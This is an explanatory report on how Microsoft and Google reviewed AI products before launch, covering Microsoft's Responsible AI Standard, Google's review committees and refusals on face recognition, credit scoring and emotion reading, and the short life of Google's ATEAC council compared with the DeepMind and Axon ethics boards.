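Under both goals, a team can cite "justifiable factors" for the differences that remain. The examples under F1 are background noise in speech recognition and image resolution in face recognition. Yet Microsoft admitted in a post about its face services that poor image quality "can be unfairly concentrated among demographic groups". Poor image quality can therefore explain a failure without making it fair, as when software fails to match people with darker skin because the camera regularly underexposes them.

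### A hypothetical loan-screening system

Suppose a Microsoft team builds a system that screens loan applications for banks. This example and all its numbers are hypothetical. The team decides to compare two groups of applicants, and in testing the system approves 60% of group A and 52% of group B. The gap is 8 percentage points. F2 would take the team through the following steps:

1. Under F2.4, the team sets its target before testing: a maximum gap of 5 percentage points. It could have chosen a relative limit instead. Group B's approval rate is about 13% lower than group A's (8 divided by 60), so a relative limit of 15% would have turned the same result into a pass.
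2. Under F2.5, the team evaluates the system against the target. It fails, because 8 is more than 5.
3. Under F2.6, the team reconsiders its training data, the features the model uses, the training algorithm and the objective function, which is the quantity that training tries to optimise. It also consults a lawyer about the trade-offs. Say it drops a feature that closely tracks where people live, and group B's approval rate rises to 53%. The gap is now 7 points. The team has to "pursue the goal" of minimising the difference, but F2.6 does not require it to reach 5.
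4. Under F2.7, it documents any justifiable factors behind the remaining gap. It might point to differences in income or existing debt. The Standard does not define "justifiable", and the team makes the first judgement itself.
5. Under F2.8, it records the results and decides how often to repeat the test.
6. Under F2.9, it publishes the remaining gap and the factors for customers. The banks can then find out about the gap, but the Standard doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants.

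The team has now completed F2, and nothing in F2 forbids release even though the gap is 2 points above the team's own limit. For every 1,000 applicants from each group, the system approves 70 fewer from group B, and the team had originally set a maximum of 50.

Unlike A5 and T1, F2 doesn't require a plan for managing the gap. A later requirement, RS3.6, calls for a plan when a system's targets are "no longer satisfied", but it is debatable whether this applies to a system that never satisfied its target.

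The sensitive-use report is more likely to stop the product. The template's first trigger includes access to credit, so under A2.2 the team must report the system to ORA and follow any extra requirements from the review. ORA could make the 5-point limit a condition of release, require a loan officer to decide every application, or advise against the project. If ORA made the limit a condition, releasing the system with a 7-point gap would break the Standard. But ORA might accept that gap if, for instance, the bank's own staff currently produced one of 12 points.

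RS3.4 might not add much here, because it covers sensitive uses that impose requirements beyond the system's intended uses, and this system is intended for lending. The system could therefore still ship, and the decision would depend much more on the judgement of the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) than on the target the team had missed. Microsoft's lawyers might also object, since discrimination law may be stricter than F2.

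### The face service in 2022

In its best-known application of the new Standard, Microsoft announced on 21 June 2022 that it would remove some features from its face service, which let outside developers add face analysis to their own software. These features guessed a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. The emotion tool sorted expressions into eight categories, including contempt, fear and neutral. Microsoft closed these features to new customers that day but let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023.

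Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022) reports that the company had been examining since at least 2021 whether emotion recognition had a scientific basis. Microsoft concluded that there was no agreed definition of "emotions" and that expressions did not reliably indicate feelings across situations, regions and groups of people. This is a failure under A3, the goal on fitness for purpose. The Impact Assessment guide gives a similar example, in which a picture of someone smiling does not realistically represent emotion because emotion is an internal state. Microsoft was also concerned that customers could use the technology's guesses about emotion to stereotype people or unfairly deny them a service. Crampton added that the gender tool recognised only two categories, which she called inconsistent with the company's values.

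Microsoft kept the same capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired sight, where the danger of misuse is smaller. The exception is harder to reconcile with the scientific objection, because guesses about a person's mood are no more accurate when the user is blind. Microsoft may have reasoned that blind people should have access to the impressions sighted people form at a glance, even if those impressions are often wrong.

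Face recognition itself stayed on sale, under the Limited Access policy that grew out of the voice-copying case. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) lists the features customers now had to apply to use, including the face service's Identify and Verify, celebrity recognition and all speaker recognition. Developers could still detect whether a picture contained a face, or check it for blur, without applying. Existing customers had a year to win approval. Uber used the software to check that a driver's face matched the ID on file. Microsoft had stopped supplying face recognition to US police in 2020. Crampton said the company had considered selling it to police in states with laws on the technology, but had decided against it for the time being.

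These changes are fairly strong evidence that the Standard affected real products, because Microsoft removed features already on the market and said it did so to make the service comply with the new rules. It is less clear how much the decision cost, since Microsoft could not say how many users the retired features had. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the New York Times that companies might be realising that some of these systems had little commercial value. He expected them to be less willing to give up targeted advertising, which he called a "cash cow", according to Jordan News.

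### What the Standard left out

The 2022 Standard, which Microsoft had re-engineered by 2026, contained no capability thresholds for hacking, biology or anything else. Its rules were based on a system's intended uses, an approach that suits a product with a few typical uses better than one that can do almost anything. For a platform technology with many possible settings, Microsoft's guide advises teams to "list one or a few examples". A large language model can draft a sermon or write malicious code, so the harms a team finds will depend heavily on which examples it chooses. Johnson and Heidari suspected when they designed their study that impact assessments might be less useful for general-purpose systems.

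The Standard did not require an outside audit. Teams defined and ran their own tests, and the formal reviewers came from Microsoft's compliance process. Some recommendations encouraged teams to talk to safety experts, customers or members of affected groups. This can improve a product, but the people consulted had no right to see the results or to object to a release.

Finally, there was no public record of decisions. Microsoft published a blank Impact Assessment template, but the Standard didn't require teams to publish the completed ones. For platform services sold to outside customers, teams had to produce a Transparency Note describing what the system could do and where it fell short. Readers might learn from the note that a system worked less well for some groups, but the Standard didn't require it to include who had approved the release, what conditions they had set, or whether the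 team had changed its targets.

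## How did Google review AI projects before launch?

Most Google teams had an AI product reviewed for ethics before launch only if they asked for a review or a reviewer picked out their project. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations, was stricter. One committee reviewed its AI products, another reviewed custom deals, and an executive council above them decided the hardest cases. These three bodies made Google's best-known refusals, which concerned face recognition, credit scoring and emotion reading.

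Most of the evidence comes from Google's own yearly updates and slides, and from interviews with its executives. Employees who spoke to Bloomberg in 2023 are the main source for checking whether review was mandatory.

### What the principles ruled out

Frey (2020), in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, dates the start of work on Google's AI Principles to mid-2017, before the company signed the Project Maven contract. The staff protest therefore can't have been the only reason for them, though it may well have influenced the list of applications that Google promised in June 2018 not to pursue:

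- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything meant for a purpose that goes against human rights or generally accepted principles of international law

The first exclusion is a balancing test, because it let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if the company believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion does not clearly cover software that only analyses drone footage, which is what staff had objected to in Project Maven.

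The exclusion on surveillance depends on accepted norms, which Google was still working out four years later. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a pilot framework that the company developed with BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Under the framework, surveillance must be at least legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate to be acceptable. Reviewers consider what the system is for, whether a government, a company or an individual will use it, and which safeguards would reduce the harm, such as compulsory face blurring. They used the framework to assess Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images. Before then, reviewers had probably applied the exclusion case by case.

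Reviewers had to weigh the seven objectives against each other for any project outside the four exclusions. Frey, who sat on both of Google Cloud's committees, wrote that the principles "rarely give us direct answers" about how to build a product.

### Three levels of review

Google announced a three-level review structure in December 2018. The Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded and led, made the first assessments. It started with about six full-time staff. User researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers worked on its reviews, some of them part-time.

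A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, sat above the team and advised on individual cases. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), these experts had "authority to make product or technology launch decisions". This is Google's clearest statement that people below the top executives could block launches, although their authority may have come from their ordinary management jobs.

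The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) handled cases that could affect several products or set a precedent. Senior product, research and business executives served on it in rotation. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, chaired the council and had also overseen the writing of the principles, according to TechNet's *Kent Walker*. The ATRC could require major changes to a project or stop it. Google also planned an outside advisory group, which became the short-lived ATEAC.

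By 2021 the levels of review had changed. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) places product teams, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience and safety, at the bottom. The Responsible Innovation team is in the middle, alongside separate committees for Cloud, health and hardware, and the ATRC remains at the top. The Alphabet-wide experts are no longer a separate level. The new arrangement probably brought in more specialist knowledge, but it also made the product teams, which wanted to launch, responsible for one of the three levels of review.

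Google's most developed separate review arrangement was for health. The company set up a Health Ethics Committee in 2020, with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business. A year later it added an informal "Health Ethics Cafe", where any employee could raise a question. The hardest cases went on to the committee.

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. That office was part of the global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Walker headed the division. The move probably gave reviewers some distance from product managers with launch deadlines. It also put them in the same part of the company as the ATRC's chair.

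### From intake to decision

Google described the procedure to Japan's communications ministry in November 2020, in slides titled Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020). A review had four steps:

1. **Intake.** An employee asks for a review, or the reviewers select a project from the pipeline of planned papers, products and deals. The central team decides which principles apply.
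2. **Analysis.** Reviewers estimate the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms. They look for similar past cases and consult specialists in subjects such as security and fairness.
3. **Adjustment.** The project team runs technical tests, for example for unfair bias, and changes its plans in response to the reviewers' advice.
4. **Decision.** The central team decides whether the project should go ahead. If the problem could affect several products, the senior executives decide instead.

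Google's undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, puts the decision before the adjustment. A team could therefore get approval before it made the changes, so somebody would have to check that it made them. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) is somewhat reassuring because it says that managers signed off on the agreed changes, which then became part of the development plan. Google noted in both documents that every review was unique, so in practice reviewers and teams probably went back and forth.

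In 2022 the reviewers adopted a more formal way to rate risk, multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency. A translation tool that constantly picks the wrong pronoun could therefore rate as high as a medical tool that very occasionally misses a tumour. Reviewers first estimated the risk without safeguards, then looked for measures to reduce it. They also had to consider the harm of not launching. That is a serious consideration for a diagnostic tool in a region with few doctors, but almost any product team can claim that its users would be worse off without the product.

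A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Common conditions were testing the product for fairness with people from varied backgrounds, or publishing a "data card" or "model card", which describes how a dataset or model was made and how well it performs. These tests and documents can reveal a problem or warn others about it, but fixing it takes further work.

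Google at first blocked its image generators, Imagen and Parti, from producing pictures of people, even in internal tests, because reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and stereotypes. Employees were disappointed, particularly because similar models from other companies had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could identify the photorealistic ones. Google used the classifier as a filter and allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph. The filter did not address stereotypes, and Google's tests still found that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. In 2022, the company decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

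### Past decisions as precedent

Google compared its use of past decisions to case law. The best-documented series of these decisions concerns text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud. In a case Google described in 2019, researchers wanted to publish a paper on a system that could learn a new voice from relatively little data. The system could help people who had lost their voices, but it could also help fraudsters impersonate someone or get past a voice-activated lock.

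The reviewers approved the paper because they thought the system needed better recordings than an impostor would find on the internet, and that listeners could still tell the copy from the real speaker. But Google decided not to release the models or the code for training them on arbitrary voices. Both reasons for publishing would weaken as voice copying improved.

Several later text-to-speech projects went to the senior executives, who had set a company-wide rule by 2020. Google said the rule allowed products to use text-to-speech with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device, but did not allow teams to release the models as open source. The rule then applied to Google Cloud's speech service and to Google Lens, an app that recognises what is in a phone camera's view.

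In early 2020, reviewers made a similar distinction between papers and working models. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley had found five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes. Publishing the methods could help forgers, but it could also help other developers build better detectors. The reviewers approved the paper but withheld the model. In 2021 Google also reported that its reviewers had decided against releasing models that generate photorealistic faces.

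Frey was wary of relying too heavily on precedent. She had tried to write a decision tree to sort projects into acceptable and unacceptable, and concluded that it was impossible because no two projects have quite the same technology, data, use and setting. The text-to-speech rule seems to have worked because it governed how Google released the technology, which reviewers could decide without knowing every use.

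### Was review compulsory?

Google did not require a review for most products, and its wording on this hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. In 2018 the company encouraged teams to consider "how and whether" its principles affected their projects. Its 2019 post *Responsible AI* gave much the same encouragement. In 2020 Google said that any employee "can request" a review, in 2021 that any employee "is encouraged to apply" for one, and in 2022 that a team "can request" one before launch.

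Product teams did not have to follow experts' advice. Synced's *A look at Google’s efforts to earn public trust through ML fairness* (2020), which covers a press briefing by Google's fairness team, reports that once the team had shared its expertise, product teams decided "whether and how" to carry out any process based on the principles.

Another public page, Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*, describes a central team that carries out ethical reviews of new AI "before launch". This description would be true even if the team reviewed only the projects brought to it, so it doesn't establish that every new AI product was reviewed.

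Employees' accounts fit the narrower reading. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of Bloomberg's investigation, cites two employees who said reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers and Google Cloud's reviews. Research on subjects such as biometrics or children had to go through a "sensitive topics" review. Dave and Dastin of Reuters trace this procedure to June 2020, before the dispute over research papers later that year. Two anonymous employees would be weak evidence on their own, but Google's own wording supports them.

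Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that product groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to get ethics reviews from his division. He said its staff instead had to persuade these groups that ethics would make their products better. However, he said that YouTube and Safe Search, which hear from customers when something goes wrong, sought reviews. Lemoine worked in the Responsible AI research division, which was separate from the Responsible Innovation team, so his remarks don't show what that team could require.

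Google had no general requirement that projects be reviewed, but by 2020 reviewers were checking the pipeline of research and customer deals for high-risk projects that needed a formal review. This let them start a review themselves if they heard about a project in time. Google has not explained what happened if a team refused.

The ATRC could also require reviews for a whole type of technology. In 2021 it decided that research on large language models could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review. By the end of 2022, LaMDA, Google's conversational model, had been through eleven reviews. The Responsible Innovation team also assessed the chatbot Bard before its release in March 2023.

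Google's Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects for privacy concerns, so the company could presumably have required an ethics review, or at least a short screening, for every AI product. Instead, teams chose whether to request an ethics review, and a team that expected objections had a good reason not to. Microsoft's policy fell between these two approaches, requiring staff to report sensitive uses.

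A voluntary system also depends on employees recognising ethical problems. More than 32,000 employees had taken some training on the principles by 2022, and Google made the course compulsory for Cloud staff who dealt with customers.

### Iced Tea and Lemonaid

One of Google Cloud's two committees reviewed general products, and the other reviewed custom deals. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, reports that Andrew Moore, who led Cloud's AI business, believed that both committees' names were acronyms but that nobody remembered what they stood for.

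The Iced Tea committee reviewed products that Google Cloud planned to sell to many customers, as well as products already on sale when the process began. Members assessed each product against every principle, discussed it live and produced a plan for making it comply. The committee could narrow a product's scope, add terms of service or guidance, or decide against offering it.

One proposal was for software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Moore said that managers could use it to watch workers or obstruct a union, and that a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents in public places. He said that Google had been wary of building it, but did not say that the committee had refused.

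Lemonaid was Google's review of deals in which a customer wanted the company to build something beyond its standard products. The review took place well before anyone signed a contract, when turning down the customer was easier. Iced Tea had already covered the standard products, so Lemonaid's reviewers could concentrate on what was unusual about the customer's plans.

Euronews reported that Lemonaid had about 20 members, while Google's 2021 update describes four senior executives who all had to agree. The committee may have shrunk after the vote that Euronews reported, or the four may have decided after hearing from a larger group.

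All four members had to agree, but if they didn't, the case could go to more senior people, who might approve it. One member could therefore delay a deal but not necessarily stop it.

### The decision not to sell general face recognition

In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The product would have been an API, which lets outside developers add a function to their own software. Google would have had little control over whether customers used it to unlock a door or to search a crowd for a protester.

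Cloud's product reviewers proposed the restriction, and the ATRC upheld it, advising the team to work on narrower products. Customers in several industries had asked for the technology, so Google gave up potential sales. Google had never made the technology generally available, so it did not have to withdraw anything.

Google's narrower product, Celebrity Recognition, was for media companies that wanted to search large film and video archives. Google commissioned BSR to study its effects on human rights, and BSR warned that customers could repurpose it for surveillance. Google then adopted several limits:

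- Only media companies that Google had vetted could use the product.
- Google narrowly defined both "celebrity" and "professionally produced" content.
- Customers could not add faces to the list, even for private use.
- Celebrities could opt out.

The ATRC approved the product on that basis. The ban on adding faces was probably the most important limit, because without it customers could have uploaded a photograph of anyone and had something close to the general product Google had refused to sell.

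Google also used face recognition in its own Nest Hub Max, a home screen with a camera. Its Face Match feature recognised members of the household and showed each their own calendar and settings. After a review, Google left the feature off by default, kept the matching on the device and tested it for differences by gender and skin tone. The 2018 decision was therefore about selling face recognition for uses Google could not foresee, and it left the company free to use the technology itself.

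### Credit scoring

Google had identified lending as a fairness risk by 2017. In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee considered a general product for assessing creditworthiness. It concluded that a system built with the technology and data then available could disadvantage people because of their gender or race. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

In September 2020, a financial services company asked Google Cloud for a custom AI system to assess borrowers, which it believed would work better than existing methods. Google Cloud, whose clients already included Deutsche Bank and HSBC, expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it. After weeks of discussion, a review committee called Lemonaid voted unanimously against the deal in October.

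The committee then set a policy of rejecting all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until Google could address the risk of discrimination. It told the sales team that Cloud still hoped to develop credit products once research on bias had advanced enough. The policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 update.

Google reports that the committee evaluated several credit deals in 2020 and decided not to pursue "many" of them, so some may have gone ahead before the policy took effect. The 2021 update refers only to custom systems, so a bank could presumably still have used Google's standard tools to train its own lending model.

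Even so, this is the strongest known example of a review committee at Google blocking a project. The committee turned away a client in a market the business wanted to enter, and ruled out every similar deal. Google has not disclosed how much the contract was worth.

### Emotion reading and the stressed caller

In 2020 the ATRC put new emotion-reading services on hold, partly because facial cues differ across cultures, but Google's older service for sorting photographs by expression stayed in place. That service looked for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, so the cultural objection seems to apply to it equally. Euronews reported no result from Iced Tea's later review of the service. Microsoft, by contrast, decided in 2022 to retire the emotion features it was already selling.

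Lemonaid considered a similar idea that used sound. A customer wanted to monitor callers to its support centres and estimate their stress from their breathing rate and tone of voice. Moore told Kahn that Google avoided the project because the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great. The system could, for example, misread a caller's accent or normal way of speaking as agitation. Kahn doesn't date the case, so it is unclear whether the committee was following the ATRC's ruling or had reached a similar view on its own.

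### How many reviews there were

Google mostly gave round figures for its reviews, and it did not always count the same thing.

| Period | Reviews reported | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June to December 2018 | more than 100 | Google |
| Year to mid-2019 | "hundreds" of projects | Google |
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | "hundreds" of projects | Google |
| 2022 | "hundreds" | Google |
| 2019 to 2022, in total | "thousands" | Google |
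| 2023 | over 500 | OODA Loop |

"Thousands" of reviews over four years means at least 2,000, or an average of 500 or more a year, so the number may not have risen much in 2023, even though Google was rushing to add generative AI to its products. Microsoft handled 300 sensitive-use cases that year, but the figures are not comparable because Google's reviews also covered research papers and datasets.

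In 2018 Google reported that most projects were in line with the principles and that it had held back "a small number" of product uses. It did not publish the number of refusals. In 2022 reviewers approved most projects they reviewed for launch, provided the teams followed their suggestions. Many of these projects were reviewed because their teams had asked for help, so they were probably easier cases than the projects nobody submitted.

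## Why did outside ethics councils not last?

Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of outsiders, to complement its internal AI review committees. It closed the council nine days later, in April 2019, before the first meeting, while the internal committees went on reviewing projects for years. Three other boards lasted longer: one that Google promised when it bought DeepMind, one that examined DeepMind's work in health, and one at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. None of the four had a publicly documented power to stop a product.

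### ATEAC's nine days

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council on 26 March 2019, at a conference in San Francisco and on the company's blog. Walker named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy and behavioural economics at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a language-technology researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
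- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company that works in energy and defence
- Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and psychology at the University of Bath
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at the University of Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace

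Google's AI ethics board was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. The agenda included face recognition and fairness in machine learning. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military uses of AI and how AI could help authoritarian states.

Google's council could give advice, but nothing Google published gave it a say over launches. Google said the members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work", but did not promise to follow their advice or to explain why when it didn't. Vox's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019) doubted that Google would use the panel for internal guidance and said it would "definitely" be used for PR.

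Acquisti withdrew on Saturday 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to say more, so it is unclear whether the choice of members influenced his decision.

On Monday 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling on Google to remove James from the council, but not to close it. According to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, they cited several of her tweets, including her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. In the letter, which Gizmodo printed in full, they argued that AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised, for example through systems that fail to recognise trans people, and that representatives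 of vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about AI.

By that evening 855 employees had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The organisers counted more than 1,600 by the end of Tuesday and over 2,300 by Thursday. The Thursday total was roughly 2% of Alphabet's workforce, and fewer than had signed the letter against Project Maven a year earlier.

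Galang (2019), in *Google’s brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*, reports that some AI researchers also wanted Gibbens off the council because her company had worked on US military drones. Google had promised only ten months earlier to let the Maven contract lapse, yet it now had a supplier of military drones helping to advise it on military AI.

Floridi said he had not known in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). He stayed on the council, but in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), he called asking for James's advice "a grave error" and said he had recommended her removal.

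Google ended ATEAC on 4 April. It told Vox that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment", and that it would find "different ways" of getting outside opinions. One way is to commission studies, like BSR's on Celebrity Recognition, though this lets the company choose the question.

### What the first meeting was for

After the closure, Bryson asked people at Google what they had expected the council, and her in particular, to do. Bryson (2019) reports in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the council was to "stress test" a draft policy on face recognition at its first meeting. Google planned to spend an entire day on it, at least a quarter of the time it expected from the members. The people she talked to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She had wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people,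 such as their posture, laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet.

The draft was probably part of the policy work that Google wanted to finish before it sold general-purpose face recognition.

Google told Bryson that it had looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not. It wanted them to be blunt, but also willing to listen and change their minds. She concluded that the company had assembled exactly the council it wanted. She thought the members would have tested the policy well and might even have reached a consensus. Without them, she wrote, everybody would be less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name critics had attacked the council.

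This prediction comes from someone who had agreed to attend the meeting, which never took place. Google has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot judge how much a day of criticism would have improved it. Still, the plan suggests that Google wanted the council for more than publicity, which would not have required showing an unfinished policy to eight outspoken people. It does not show that Google would have changed the policy in response, and Bryson herself says that the council was never meant to have executive control.

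### Why Google closed it

Most critics blamed the choice of members. Floridi thought that Google had misjudged what representation meant. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong, the philosopher Patrick Lin compared an ethics council with one philosopher to a law council with one lawyer. Bryson answered such complaints by saying that ATEAC was not an ethics board and that its members were meant to know different things. Some Google employees defended James's appointment as a way to bring in more views, or at least as shrewd politics, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*.

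The choice of James explains the protest better than it explains why Google closed the council. The letter's signers and Floridi had asked Google to remove James, which would have left six members. Bryson wrote on Twitter that she had been waiting to see whether Google would stand by its decision or fix it, and that she had found it "incredible" when people told her Google would simply give up.

Google may have felt that it could neither keep James nor remove her. Keeping her meant a longer fight with its own staff, and removing her would have angered conservatives who already accused the company of political bias. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, noting that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the suggestion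 is correct, a council without James would have lost part of its purpose.

Google also gave its staff no say. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had asked the company to include them and marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite. Google had not explained how it chose the members. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought that more context might have led to a different discussion. Bryson's post, written after the closure, seems to be the fullest public account of the selection criteria. Consulting staff first would probably not have persuaded many of them to accept James, but Google would have heard the objection while it could still change the list quietly.

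Other critics pointed to the council's lack of power. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, said such a body needs the authority to say no to projects. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on Project Maven, said companies that set up oversight that cannot restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all" (O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*).

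These are good reasons to doubt that ATEAC would have achieved much, but they don't explain why it lasted only nine days. Employees objected to James because they feared she would have influence, and they would presumably have objected more if the council could veto products. The weak mandate made the council easy to close, because no product launch depended on its approval.

Google said it ended its council because of the "current environment". James gave a fuller version of this explanation in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), writing that employees had responded to her appointment with name-calling and that American public life was becoming less tolerant of disagreement. She compared their hostility with what she had faced in 1961, when she was one of two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. Bryson, who describes herself as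 a liberal, also objected to "bullying and shunning" and said she would have tried to persuade James in the meetings.

The council might have lasted longer in a calmer climate, but people would still have disputed who belonged on it. Tensions were high at the time, and some 20,000 Google employees had walked out a few months earlier over the company's handling of sexual harassment. But the objections to James and Gibbens concerned things Google already knew when it chose the members. The letter cited positions James had taken in public, and the complaint about Gibbens was about military contracts, which Google's staff had already fought over.

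### Three boards that lasted longer

The table compares ATEAC with the other three.

| Body | Dates | Known powers | Access to information | Publication | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATEAC | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | Advice | Google planned to share a draft policy | Google planned one report | Google closed it after staff protests |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Promised in January 2014; end date not public | Contract not public | DeepMind presented its plans at one meeting or more | None | No public account |
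| DeepMind Health's reviewers | February 2016 to late 2018 | Advice; could commission outside studies | Broad, without non-disclosure agreements | A report each year | DeepMind Health moved to Google |
| Axon's AI ethics board | April 2018 to June 2022 | Advice | Axon consulted it on products in development | Public reports | Most members resigned |

#### DeepMind's ethics board

Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. The public learned of the promise through a leak. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, but for years the company would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever formally met.

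DeepMind's board may have been the most powerful of the four on paper. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported, from an anonymous source, that a contract gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) that DeepMind created. That would be a far stronger mandate than ATEAC's, but it would apply only to a technology that did not yet exist. Outsiders also cannot check the contract's wording.

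*The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong review of the book, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The passage refers to the founding of OpenAI, a rival laboratory, in December 2015.

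That is how Hassabis saw it, but it shows a difficulty with giving outsiders access. The people who understand a technology well enough to oversee it often have their own plans for it. After such an experience, a company will probably share less or look for overseers with no stake in the field, who may find the technology harder to follow.

DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Those talks failed in 2021, and press reports at the time said a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The original board never published anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed any decisions or when it stopped operating. If a member had resigned in protest, few outsiders would have known why.

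#### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind's health unit worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), to develop Streams, an app that alerts doctors when test results suggest a kidney injury. The unit also appointed nine outsiders to examine its work.

 reviewers did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that they had broad access to the unit's work and could commission outside analysis at DeepMind's expense. The company's one stipulation was that they publish a report every year. The chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) also included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

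Sources disagree about when the panel began. Its first report says DeepMind announced the panel and the health unit together in February 2016, while the Science Media Centre says DeepMind approached the members in June. The date matters because DeepMind (2017) said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". *New Scientist* revealed the extent of DeepMind's access to Royal Free patient records at the end of April 2016. February is better supported, and it puts the panel only about two months ahead of the criticism.

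The reviewers met every quarter and used their freedom to publish. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reports that in June 2018 they called on DeepMind Health to be open about its business model. According to MobiHealthNews' *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*, they also wanted it to specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and "what data could ever be transferred to them". DeepMind replied publicly to both of the panel's reports.

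Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was handing the health unit to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the panel. The reviewers had asked the right question about Alphabet, but they could not delay the transfer until they got an answer. DeepMind Health had given them their access and their right to publish, and they lost both when the unit moved to Google.

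#### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon set up its ethics board in April 2018, with members who included AI researchers, privacy advocates and former police chiefs. The board could only advise, but Axon at first followed its advice. In June 2019 the board published a report advising against face recognition on police body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and performed worse for some groups. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

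Axon later asked the board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. The members studied the idea for more than a year and, in May 2022, voted eight to four against it. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones that could be stationed in schools, a plan that went well beyond the trial the board had just rejected. Although the members had disagreed about police drones, they publicly objected to how Axon had gone about the new plan.

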